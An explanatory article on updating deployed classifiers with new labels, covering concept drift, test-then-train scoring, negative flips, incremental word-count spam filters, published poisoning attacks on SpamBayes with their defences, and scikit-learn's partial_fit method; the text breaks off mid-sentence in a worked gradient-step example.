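# Updating deployed classifiers with new labelled examples

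## What it means to update a classifier in use

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an email filter classifies each message as "spam" or "not spam", and a bank's fraud detector classifies each payment as "fraudulent" or "genuine". Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. A developer gathers labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the class someone judged correct, and runs a training procedure that searches for a rule that fits them. If the rule also works on new inputs, the developer puts it into service. A classifier is deployed once people or other programs rely on its predictions.

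New labelled examples keep arriving after a classifier is deployed, as when users mark messages as spam or cardholders dispute payments they never made. Updating the classifier means using these examples to change it. An update may raise accuracy, make some previously correct predictions wrong, or, quite often, do both.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a filter that selects property news for a reader searching for an apartment. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, but those about holiday homes are not. A developer could train the filter on, say, 1,000 old articles that the reader has sorted by hand. Using the filter then produces new labels, because opening an article is a fair sign that it was relevant. Gama and colleagues describe this process as a loop: the program predicts the class of a new input,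 later receives the true class, which reveals any error, and can then use the example for an update.

### Four things the owner can do

The owner, meaning whoever runs the filter, can leave it frozen and use the new labels to measure how well it still performs.

The owner can also add the new articles to a store of examples that the filter consults, or adjust the numbers inside the filter to fit the new articles better. Both are incremental updates, which use only the new labelled examples instead of retraining the classifier on the old ones as well.

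The owner can also use full retraining, which means discarding the filter and training a replacement from scratch on a chosen set of old and new articles. This is the easiest option to reason about, but the owner must keep old examples and decide which are still relevant. Gama and colleagues explain that a short window of recent examples lets the replacement catch up quickly after a change but makes it worse in stable periods, when more data would have helped. The volume of data can also rule out full retraining. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) write in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that antivirus firms cannot keep retraining on everything because there are roughly 450,000 new malicious programs a day.

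### What one added example changes

Freezing and full retraining are open to any classifier. Which incremental update is possible depends on how the classifier holds what it has learned.

A lazy learner stores labelled examples and generalises from them only when it makes a prediction. The nearest-neighbour method, for instance, finds the stored articles most similar to the new one and takes a vote among their labels. An update adds an example to the store, and it can change a prediction only if that example is among the closest matches. The store takes up memory, and every prediction requires a search.

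A parametric learner compresses its examples into a fixed number of numerical parameters and predicts from those, so it no longer needs the examples after training. An update has to change the parameters, and many predictions depend on the same ones. Training on a single new article about a beach house can therefore shift the score of an article about mortgage rates.

Gama and colleagues describe a news filter, built by Billsus and Pazzani in 2000, that combined two kinds of model. A parametric model represented a reader's long-term interests, and a nearest-neighbour model represented short-term interests using a fixed number of recently liked stories.

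Incremental learning and lazy learning are both decades old. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron adjusted its parameters one example at a time, and in the 1980s Jeffrey Schlimmer, Douglas Fisher and Paul Utgoff, among others, worked on "incremental" versions of rule and decision-tree learning. David Aha, Dennis Kibler and Marc Albert published their instance-based learning algorithms in 1991. Aha used the term "lazy" in the title of a 1997 book, in contrast to "eager" learning, which generalises in advance.

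Some incremental updates lose nothing compared with full retraining. An exact update is one that gives the same classifier as full retraining on all the examples. For a lazy learner that keeps everything this is automatic, since its training consists of storing. Some parametric learners manage it too. Suppose the news filter keeps, for each class, the average number of home-buying words per article, and assigns a new article to the class with the closer average. Nine relevant articles have an average of 4, and a tenth arrives with 14 such words. The update needs only the old average *m*, the count *n* and the new value *x*:

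*m*′ = *m* + (*x* − *m*)/(*n* + 1) = 4 + (14 − 4)/10 = 5

Averaging all ten articles from scratch also gives 50/10 = 5, so the owner could have deleted the first nine. Learners based on counts, such as the naive Bayes spam filter, work the same way. Neural networks generally do not, because their usual update is a gradient step, a small shift of the parameters that reduces the error on the new example, and the final parameters depend on the order of the examples and the number of steps.

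An exact update produces the same classifier as retraining on all the data, which is desirable only while all the labels remain correct. If the reader has lost interest in houses, the update preserves the influence of 1,000 obsolete labels.

### How the data drift

Distribution drift is a change over time in the inputs, in how common the classes are, or in which class is correct for an input. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its class. The three changes are then changes in p(*x*), in p(*y*) and in p(*y*|*x*), the probability of a class given the input. Gama and colleagues illustrate all three with the property reader:

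- The news site hires a new editor and the writing style changes. The inputs have drifted, but houses are still relevant.
- A crisis brings more articles on houses and fewer on holiday homes. The class shares have drifted.
- The reader buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination. The same article that was relevant last month is now irrelevant, and the reverse. This is concept drift.

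Usage varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for all three changes and calls the last one "real drift".

Concept drift plainly calls for an update, and the other two sometimes may as well. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, leave those two out of their synthetic experiments on the ground that neither requires the model to adapt. That seems too hasty, since inputs can become concentrated in a region where the training set had few examples, as Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. The correct classes there have not changed, but the classifier learned them only roughly. For the news filter, this might be a sudden run of articles about houseboats.

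Class shares can matter as well, by Bayes' theorem: p(*y*|*x*) = p(*x*|*y*) p(*y*) / p(*x*). Suppose the phrase "sea view" appears in 10% of articles on houses and 40% of articles on holiday homes, and the filter uses no other evidence. With equal numbers of both, the probability that an article containing the phrase is relevant is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If the crisis pushes houses to 90% of the stream, the probability rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04), about 69%. The best guess for such an article changes from irrelevant to relevant, although no article's correct class has changed. If the words separate the classes cleanly, a change in class shares doesn't alter the best guess, and the filter can stay as it is.

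Some kinds of drift are also easier for an owner to notice than others. A change in the inputs is visible without any labels, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out, but a change in the correct class typically is not. When the reader buys a house, for example, the correct class of some articles changes, but the news stream looks the same as before.

Drift takes several forms over time. It is abrupt if the reader signs the contract and drops the old interest overnight. It is gradual if, as in the survey by Gama and colleagues, the reader moves on to holiday homes but keeps returning to houses for some weeks, during which the labels contradict one another. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as when a reader looks at holiday homes every spring. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. A single article opened by mistake is noise,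 and the filter should not adapt to it.

Which examples the owner should keep depends on the form of the change. After an abrupt and permanent change, old examples mostly make the classifier less accurate. If a reader's preferences change with the seasons, labels from last spring are better evidence at the start of this spring than labels from last week.

### Scoring a classifier while it runs

The owner of a deployed classifier needs to track how well it performs, and the common method is test-then-train evaluation. The classifier predicts the class of each new example, and when the true class arrives, the owner records whether the prediction was correct. Only then does the classifier learn from that example. Every example is used for both testing and training, but the classifier is never tested on an example it has already learned from. The method is also called "prequential" evaluation,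 and Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, trace it to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984.

Owners usually discount old results, because a correct prediction from two years ago is poor evidence of how well the classifier works today. They can score only the last few hundred cases, or multiply the weight of every past result by a factor slightly below 1 each time a new one comes in. With a factor of 0.99, the score effectively averages over roughly 100 cases.

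Prati and de Faria stress that a classifier's accuracy can fall when the class proportions change, even if it performs just as well on each class. Suppose the news filter recognises 95% of irrelevant articles and 70% of relevant ones. When one article in ten is relevant, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. When half are relevant, its accuracy is 82.5%. An alarm based only on overall accuracy would go off, so Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring the rates for each class separately.

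Test-then-train evaluation also assumes that the correct label arrives straight after the prediction, but often it doesn't. Label delay, the time between a prediction and its correct label, can be weeks for a disputed card payment and lasts until the follow-up for a clinical prediction. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) includes the extreme case of infinite delay, in which the label never arrives.

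Sometimes the classifier's own output prevents a label from arriving. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay but, as Prati and de Faria note, learns nothing about the rejected ones. Likewise, if the news filter wrongly hides an article, the reader can't open it and correct the mistake. A score that covers only the labelled cases can then be badly wrong.

Delayed labels hold back the update and also make the accuracy score out of date. Awad and Sengar explain that, under the standard procedure, the owner scores the prediction the classifier made when the input arrived, even if other labels have changed the classifier several times since. With a delay of 30 days, today's accuracy figure describes decisions from a month ago and does not reflect a concept drift that began last week. Owners can instead watch for shifts in the inputs or in the mix of predictions. Cerqueira and colleagues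 point out that this assumes such shifts accompany a loss of accuracy, which is not true in the case of the reader who bought a house.

If a decision can wait, the owner can run the input through the classifier again after updating it with other labels. Awad and Sengar tested this on 12 data streams with 15 classifiers. Rerunning inputs recovered accuracy lost to delay on streams with active drift but made no difference on stable ones, as one would expect, since the newer version has little to add there.

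### Forgetting and flips

Test-then-train evaluation scores the classifier on incoming examples, so it can miss a loss of accuracy on inputs that have become rare. To find that loss, the owner has to run the updated classifier on earlier data. A fall in accuracy on earlier data after an update is called forgetting, and it isn't always a fault. Cossu and colleagues observe that when a new concept contradicts an old one, the classifier should not preserve both. For example, a filter should stop recommending houses to the new homeowner. A test for forgetting therefore makes sense only on cases whose labels are still correct.

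Accuracy is an average, so two versions of a classifier with similar accuracy can fail on different inputs. A negative flip is a case that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is a case that the old version got wrong and the new version classifies correctly. The negative and positive flip rates are the shares of all tested cases that are negative and positive flips.

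Suppose the owner tests the old and new versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right. The new version gets 30 of those wrong but correctly classifies 50 that the old version got wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

An update that raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 inputs can have a negative flip rate of 3%, meaning that 30 inputs the old version classified correctly are now misclassified. The two accuracy figures alone don't show these new errors. The update also corrects 50 earlier errors, but that doesn't help the people who depended on the 30 inputs that now fail.

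Forgetting and flips are linked by simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the number of cases both versions get right, *b* the negative flips, *c* the positive flips and *n* the total. The old accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the new accuracy is (*a* + *c*)/*n*. Subtracting the new from the old, *a* cancels:

forgetting = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

In the example, forgetting is 3% − 5% = −2 percentage points, which is a gain. Researchers often measure forgetting against the best of all earlier versions. Ghiani and colleagues, who set out this identity, note that it then holds only if the version just before the update was the best one. If an older version had scored 93% on these 1,000 cases, forgetting would be 1 point, even though the latest update improved the classifier.

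Forgetting is the difference between the share of cases an update breaks and the share it repairs, so very different updates can have the same value. Ghiani and colleagues illustrate this with two updates that have identical forgetting, though one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten but repairs more. In malware detection the second update is worse, because each broken case may be a malicious program that the old version caught and the new one misses.

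Measured updates show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) updated an image classifier to cover additional classes. In one experiment, its error on the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but the negative flip rate on those classes was 6.14%. By the identity, the positive flip rate must have been about 9.4%, so roughly two images went from right to wrong for every three that went from wrong to right.

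Papers can use different denominators for such figures. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count negative flips as a share of only the cases that the old version got right, which would turn the 3% above into 30/900, or 3.3%. In their study of language models, five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that the older version had solved in one programming test.

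Full retraining does not by itself prevent negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image-recognition network twice on the same data. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but replacing one network with the other produced a negative flip rate of 6.44%. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs can reach the same error rate while making mistakes on different examples. Retraining from scratch to add a few hundred labels may therefore break far more old cases than those labels have any bearing on. Yan and colleagues note that keeping a copy of the old model brings the negative flip rate to zero but does not reduce error.

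## A spam filter that learns from its user

A word-counting spam filter keeps a table of how many spam and how many legitimate messages have contained each word. When a user marks a message as spam, the filter adds one to the spam count of each word in it. This process has none of the randomness that makes two training runs of a neural network give different results. Paul Graham popularised the idea in his August 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, and volunteers soon wrote free filters based on it, including SpamBayes for personal mail. SpamAssassin and Rspamd, two filters for mail servers, combine a word counter with hand-written rules.

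### Nothing but counts

The underlying method is naive Bayes. It applies Bayes' theorem to the words of a message and treats them as independent of one another within each class, which is the naive part. The odds of spam are the probability that the message is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate. For a message with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ,

odds = p(spam)/p(legitimate) × p(*w*₁|spam)/p(*w*₁|legitimate) × … × p(*w*ₙ|spam)/p(*w*ₙ|legitimate)

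The filter estimates every term by counting. For instance, it estimates p(*w*|spam) as the number of spam messages that contained *w* divided by the total number of spam messages.

Suppose a filter has counted 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" appeared in 20 of the spam and 2 of the legitimate ones. The word therefore multiplies the odds of spam by 0.20/0.02 = 10. The user then starts a job in accounts and marks ten more messages as legitimate, all containing "invoice".

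| State of the filter | Spam with "invoice" | Legitimate with "invoice" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 10 |
| After adding ten messages | 20 of 100 | 12 of 110 | 1.8 |
| After subtracting them again | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 10 |

Suppose a new message contains both "invoice" and "meeting", and "meeting" has appeared in 5 spam and 25 legitimate messages. Before the update, the odds that the message is spam are 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2, a 67% chance. If none of the ten messages in the update contained "meeting", the odds afterwards are 100/110 × 1.83 × 0.22 = 0.37, a 27% chance.

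This update is exact, since counting all 210 messages from scratch, in any order, gives the same table. The owner can also remove a message by subtracting its counts, which leaves the filter as it would have been without that message. To do this, the owner needs the message, or at least its words, because the table doesn't record which message contributed to which count.

Real filters add some machinery on top. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the version in SpamBayes. Each word gets a score between 0 and 1, which is its ratio *r* turned into *r*/(1 + *r*), so "invoice" falls from 0.91 to 0.65 in the example. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

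*f*(*w*) = (*s* × *x* + *N*(*w*) × score) / (*s* + *N*(*w*))

Here *x* is the neutral value, *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages containing the word, and *s* sets the weight of the neutral value. With *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a word seen only in spam gets 0.75 after one message and about 0.95 after ten. SpamBayes uses a chi-squared test to combine up to 150 of the most telling words into one score for the message. By default, it treats messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate and those scoring above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". These steps are all fixed calculations on the counts, so the update stays exact.

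### Where the labels come from

In SpamAssassin, the user or the mail server's administrator trains the filter by running a program called *sa-learn* on a folder of spam or a folder of legitimate mail. The program keeps two main files. One holds the word counts and the date each word last appeared. The other lists the messages already counted and the class each was counted under. A user who filed a message wrongly can run the program again with the right label, and it subtracts the message from one class before adding it to the other. A "forget" option only subtracts the message. The list also stops the program from counting a message twice, so a user can safely run it on the same folder every night.

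The developers recommend at least 1,000 messages of each class and found little gain beyond about 5,000. They also warn against training on spam and legitimate mail from different periods. If the spam is older, the filter will treat an old date stamp as evidence of spam.

Rspamd has similar commands for adding a message to either class. By default, it does not classify messages statistically until it has at least 200 of each class. An administrator can configure it to keep separate counts for each user or domain.

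Most users supply few labels, though. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how this affects Gmail, where labels come from the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons and many people never press either one. Suppose a new spam campaign gets past the filter and fewer than half of the recipients report it. If Google counted every unreported message in an inbox as legitimate, most copies of the new spam would go into training with the wrong label. The problem is worse in the spam folder, because hardly anyone looks there for misfiled mail. To reduce the problem, Google's engineers used several rules of thumb to choose messages for training.

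The "unsure" class in SpamBayes makes it easier for users to correct the filter. Meyer reports in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* that it typically takes in between one and five per cent of messages. People are more willing to check a small folder of doubtful mail than a huge folder of spam, and they correct the messages where the filter most needs it.

Filters can also label mail without the user. SpamAssassin's hand-written rules each add or subtract points, and a message with 5 points or more normally counts as spam. When learning automatically, SpamAssassin by default adds a message to the spam counts only if it scores above 12 points, with at least 3 from the header and 3 from the body, and to the legitimate counts only if it scores below 0.1. This total excludes the word counter's own score, because the developers' experiments indicated strongly that training the counter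 on its own classifications does not work well. Rspamd can learn automatically too. It skips a message that its word counter has already placed in the class it would be added to, and it stops adding to the larger class when that class gets about 11% ahead of the other.

*On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* examines how much worse these automatic labels are than a person's. Cormack and Lynam replayed all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, in their original order. Four in five were spam. They used test-then-train evaluation and varied what SpamAssassin learned from.

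| What SpamAssassin learned from | Spam missed | Legitimate mail lost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.51% | 0.07% |
| Automatic labels from its rules (the default) | 7.49% | 0.07% |
| Its own final verdicts | 8.11% | 0.11% |
| Nothing (rules only) | 9.49% | 0.19% |

Automatic learning closed only about a quarter of the gap between no learning and learning from correct labels. But it reduced the number of legitimate messages lost from 17 to 6 out of 9,038, although these counts are small. It is unclear from the trial which automatic method is better, because learning from final verdicts did worse at the standard threshold but slightly better when Cormack and Lynam averaged over all possible thresholds. The trial also makes learning from correct labels look better than it would be in practice, because the simulated user reported every mistake immediately and never made an error.

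### Every message or only the mistakes

A user who corrects the filter can add every message to its counts or only the ones it got wrong. SpamAssassin's developers say that keeping and sorting all the mail gives the best results, while the SpamBayes project recommends training only on mistakes and unsure messages. Published trials have also produced conflicting results.

Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, tested a spam filter on 4,147 messages in ten random orders and counted the errors on the last 500 of each, 5,000 tests in all. Training on every message gave 149 errors. Training only on the messages the filter got wrong gave 69 and took half the computing time. Going over the old messages repeatedly until the filter got practically all of them right gave 54, but it took 20 hours instead of 3 and required the owner to keep all the mail.

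Training on errors did clearly better in this test, but the test had two problems. Shuffling the mail removed any drift. The filter also had room for only a million features, which included combinations of words as well as single words, and it randomly reduced old counts when it ran out of space. Training on everything fills the space sooner, so these reductions may have caused some of the 149 errors.

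A larger trial used a public collection of 92,189 messages from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search and filtering software. The results sheet for the filter DSPAM, *dspam*, compares the two methods with the rest of the filter unchanged:

| Training method | Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 0.26% (103) | 1.79% (944) | 1,047 |
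| Only errors | 1.04% (408) | 0.99% (525) | 933 |

Training on errors produced fewer mistakes overall but lost four times as many legitimate messages. Most people would rather delete a spam message than miss a job offer, so the method in the first row is probably better for them.

Meyer found the same trade-off with SpamBayes on the same collection. When SpamBayes trained only on its mistakes instead of on every message, missed spam fell from 4.27% to 1.47%, but lost legitimate mail rose from 0.26% to 0.86%. Meyer had expected training on every message to do worst, and suspected that the extra lost mail came from another change in the second run, which also counted pairs of words. The DSPAM figures suggest that the training method alone could have caused the increase.

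Training on everything can hurt partly because words are not independent. A SpamBayes developer's mailing-list message, *Reduced training test results*, describes mail from the python.org lists, where every message carries about a dozen tokens (words and other fragments that the filter counts) that all indicate it came from python.org. With several hundred legitimate list messages a day and only a few spam a week, each token becomes very strong evidence of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes then counts the same fact a dozen times, which makes spam sent through the list hard to catch. Training only on errors stops adding to these counts once the filter classifies the list mail correctly.

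Training on errors also gives up an advantage of counting, which is that the order of the mail doesn't affect the result. The update is still exact for the messages used, but which messages are used depends on what the filter got wrong at the time. Two users who receive the same mail in a different order can therefore end up with different filters.

### Poisoning the counts

Exact updating does not protect a filter from bad examples, and an attacker can exploit this by getting chosen messages into the training data. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues tested such an attack on SpamBayes. They imagined an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can send it messages and choose their text but not their headers. The organisation always correctly labels these messages as spam, so the harm comes from the words in them.

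In the simplest version, the dictionary attack, each message contains an English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the organisation trains its filter on these messages as spam, nearly every word its staff use becomes a stronger sign of spam.

A few attack messages are enough because they can greatly change a rare word's score. Suppose the filter has seen 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "geothermal" appeared in 1 of the spam and 10 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, good evidence of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages containing the word, it has appeared in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score is 0.91. If a more common word had appeared in 50 spam and 500 legitimate messages, the same number of attack messages containing it would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. But ordinary messages contain plenty of rare words, and SpamBayes gives the most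 weight to words with extreme scores.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on real mail from the TREC collection, using 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Their more effective word list, the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages containing this list, 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An administrator who checked message sizes could notice the attack because its messages are enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, those using the Usenet list contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

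A focused attack is harder to spot. The attacker wants to hide one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include, including the names of companies, products and employees. The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 ordinary messages plus 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

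The main defence tested, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each new message would affect the filter before adding it to the training data. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new one, and compares their errors on 50 further messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if the average increase in errors is too large. The test caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. This gap is rather narrow for such a small experiment.

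The defence failed against the focused attack because the damage falls on a message that hasn't arrived yet, so tests on old mail don't reveal it. A second defence, which reset the thresholds after each round of training, kept legitimate mail out of the spam class under the dictionary attack but classified almost all spam as "unsure".

Attackers can also submit false labels. *Attacks against machine learning*, by Google's anti-abuse lead, Bursztein (2018), reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam messages in Gmail as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail does much more than count words, since it combines several classifiers with a sender reputation system, but the earlier table shows how such reports affect word counts. The counts would be the same if the ten "invoice" messages that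 the accounts clerk marked as legitimate were instead spam that a spammer had reported as legitimate.

Bursztein recommends three precautions. The owner should limit how much any one user or small group of addresses can contribute to the training data. Before releasing a new version, the owner should run it beside the old one on the same traffic and count the verdicts that flip in either direction. The new version should also have to pass a fixed test on carefully chosen spam and legitimate mail. Like Reject On Negative Impact, a fixed test can only catch damage to the kinds of message it contains.

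Keeping separate counts for each user, as in Rspamd, also protects users from false reports, because a spammer's reports then change only the spammer's own filter. It doesn't stop a dictionary attack, because the attack messages arrive in the victim's own mail. If the victim discovers the attack, subtracting those messages from the counts removes the damage completely, provided the messages have been kept.

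### Why old counts are slow to change

Exactness becomes a drawback under concept drift. Yerazunis gives an example from December 2003. A company named Habeas owned the copyright in a haiku and licensed it only to senders who followed its rules for honest email, so the haiku was a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers copied it, and in one stream of test mail it became a sign of spam in less than a week.

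The more messages a filter has already counted, the more slowly it adapts. If the poem appeared in 10 of 100 legitimate messages and in none of 100 spam messages, the filter needs 12 new spam messages containing it before the poem counts as evidence of spam. If the poem appeared in 1,000 of 10,000 legitimate messages and in none of 10,000 spam messages, the filter needs 1,112. The proportions are the same, but the second filter needs nearly a hundred times as many new messages.

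Both server filters delete old entries, but mainly to save space. When its table gets too large, SpamAssassin removes the words that have gone longest without appearing in a message or contributing to a verdict. As Apache, which maintains SpamAssassin, notes on its wiki, the most important words are therefore never removed. A word in daily use keeps all its counts, including those from years ago. Rspamd's *Bayes expiry module* instead keeps words that strongly favour one class indefinitely, and keeps words that are about equally common in both for only ten days. The words of the Habeas poem would have been among the protected entries when the spammers first copied it.

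Deleting a word also makes the filter's table inexact. The table no longer matches a fresh count of all the mail, and subtracting an old message that contained the word no longer restores the earlier state.

An owner who wants the filter to adapt faster can keep the messages and subtract each one from the table when it reaches a certain age, or rebuild the table from recent mail. Meyer tried rebuilding SpamBayes from the latest 1,000 messages of each class after every mistake. This was too slow to finish on the largest collections, and the results were mixed. On the personal mail from Cormack and Lynam's trial, it lost less legitimate mail than ordinary training on mistakes, 0.82% against 1.45%, but missed slightly more spam.

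Old counts may matter less in practice than the Habeas case suggests. Spam got harder to recognise during Cormack and Lynam's eight-month trial. SpamAssassin's fixed rules missed an estimated 7.7% of it at the start and 11.4% at the end, but none of the learning filters got worse. Much new spam probably contains new words, and a word without a history gets a strong score after a few messages. But every filter in the trial started empty, so none had years of old counts to overcome.

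## The partial_fit method in scikit-learn

A spam filter can have its own update code, but developers of most other classifiers start from a general library. In Python that library is often scikit-learn, a free collection of machine learning methods. Pepy.tech's *scikit-learn* page lists about 188 million downloads in 30 days, including those by automated test systems. The current series, 1.9, dates from June 2026, according to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026).

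A scikit-learn classifier has a `fit` method, which trains it on labelled examples, and usually a `predict` method, which returns classes for new inputs. Some classifiers also have `partial_fit`, the library's method for incremental updates, which adjusts the classifier from its current state using new labelled examples.

### Starting afresh or continuing

This news filter learns from old articles, then from new ones. `X` holds the inputs, one row of numbers per article, and `y` holds their labels.

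```python
model = SGDClassifier(loss="log_loss")
model.partial_fit(X_old, y_old, classes=["irrelevant", "relevant"])
model.partial_fit(X_new, y_new)
model.predict(X_next)
```

If the third line called `fit` instead, the filter would lose everything it had learned from the old articles, without an error message. For example, calling `fit` with 20 new articles on a filter trained on 1,000 leaves a filter trained only on the 20. Setting `warm_start=True` makes `fit` start from the old parameters, but `fit` then keeps training on the 20 articles until the error on them stops falling, which can undo much of the earlier learning.

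According to the scikit-learn glossary, using `partial_fit` after `fit` "results in undefined behavior", so the library as a whole does not guarantee that a classifier trained with `fit` can be updated with `partial_fit` after deployment. The documentation for `SGDClassifier` suggests that this sequence does work there, since `partial_fit` continues the count of examples seen so far. An owner who expects to update a classifier can avoid this problem by using `partial_fit` from the beginning, with several passes over the first training set.

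### Which classifiers offer it

scikit-learn's *Strategies to scale computationally* lists five classifiers with the method. They store quite different things, so the same call gives different guarantees.

| Classifier | What it keeps | Is the update exact? |
|---|---|---|
| MultinomialNB, BernoulliNB (naive Bayes) | Counts | Yes |
| Perceptron, SGDClassifier | One weight per input feature, for each class if there are more than two | No |
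| MLPClassifier (a small neural network) | Several layers of weights | No |

Scikit-learn's nearest-neighbour classifiers have no `partial_fit` method, although a lazy learner only needs to store each new example. The owner of such a classifier adds the example to the stored data and calls `fit` on all of it. Decision trees and random forests also lack `partial_fit`, and calling `fit` on them builds the trees again.

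### What the owner must settle first

The first call to `partial_fit` must list every class the classifier will ever predict. A linear classifier with more than two classes keeps a separate row of weights for each class and trains each row to tell its class from all the others. The first batch may contain no examples of some class, so the library can't work out the full list from the labels. The copy of *multiclass.py* in Debian, a Linux distribution, raises an error if the first call omits the classes or a later call gives a different list.

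The owner therefore can't add a class such as "sponsored" to a filter that has been running for a year. The first call can declare classes that have no examples yet, so the owner could reserve a spare one. Until real examples of the spare class arrive, every article serves only as a negative example for it.

The input columns must also be planned in advance, because every batch must have the same number of them. A common way to turn text into numbers is to build a vocabulary from the first batch and give each word a column. If "houseboat" first appears six months later, it has no column. Rebuilding the vocabulary could move other words to different columns, so that the weight learned for "garden" would apply to "mortgage".

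The scikit-learn developers recommend a stateless method called the hashing trick. A fixed formula computes the column number from the word's spelling, so every word has the same column from the start. The drawbacks are that two words can share a column and that the owner can't easily look up which word a weight belongs to.

SGDClassifier works best with features that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which scikit-learn's StandardScaler produces by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The scaler has its own `partial_fit` method, so it can be updated as the inputs drift, but each update can change the scaled value the classifier receives for the same raw input. For example, if a feature has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a raw value of 60 becomes 1. If new data move the mean to 55 and the standard deviation to 12.5, the same 60 becomes 0.4. With an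 unchanged weight of 2, the feature's contribution to the classifier's score falls from 2 to 0.8.

Freezing the scaler avoids this, but drifting inputs may then fall far outside the range the classifier was trained on. Word frequencies and yes/no features don't need scaling, which removes the problem for many text classifiers.

scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* guide recommends joining the scaler and the classifier in a Pipeline, an object that runs both in order. According to the tutorial site calmcode, however, the standard Pipeline has no `partial_fit`, and its own add-on package, scikit-partial, supplies one that does. Without the add-on, the owner has to update each part by hand.

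Class weights make mistakes on a rare class count for more. With the "balanced" setting, `fit` computes them from the labels:

weight of a class = number of examples / (number of classes × examples of that class)

For 900 irrelevant and 100 relevant articles, the balanced weights are 0.56 and 5. In a batch of ten with five of each, both would be 1, so an article's weight would depend on which others arrived with it. `partial_fit` doesn't allow `class_weight='balanced'`. According to the error message, visible in a code review on GitHub, the owner should compute the weights separately instead. Fixed weights go out of date if the class shares drift, but the owner can correct for this by passing a weight for each example in each call.

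### The gradient step

SGDClassifier learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. With the setting `log_loss` it trains a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. For an input *x*, weights *w* and a bias *b*, the score and the probability of class 1 are

*z* = *w*·*x* + *b*

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

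The classifier predicts class 1 when *p* is above 0.5, which happens when *z* is above 0. The error it tries to reduce is −log *p* if the correct label *y* is 1, and −log(1 − *p*) if it is 0. In both cases the derivative of the error with respect to the score is *p* − *y*, so one step with learning rate *η* is

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*p* − *y*)*x*

*b* ← *b* − *η*(*p* − *y*)

Scikit-learn also shrinks the weights very slightly at each step to keep them small, which the following example leaves out.

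Suppose a classifier has weights (1, −1), a bias of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. A new example (1, 2) arrives with label 1. Its score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the predicted probability of label 1, *p*, is 0.27 and the prediction is wrong. The update adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.37 times the input to the weights, giving (1.37, −0.27), and sets the bias to 0.37. The predicted probability of label 1 for this example is now 0.77.

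| Example | Correct label | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| Earlier (1, 1.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.79 |

The step has turned the earlier example into a negative flip. The updated model gives that example a higher probability of class 1 than it gives the example that caused the change.

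The reason is that one step moves the score of every other input *x*′ by

0.366 × (*x*·*x*′ + 1)

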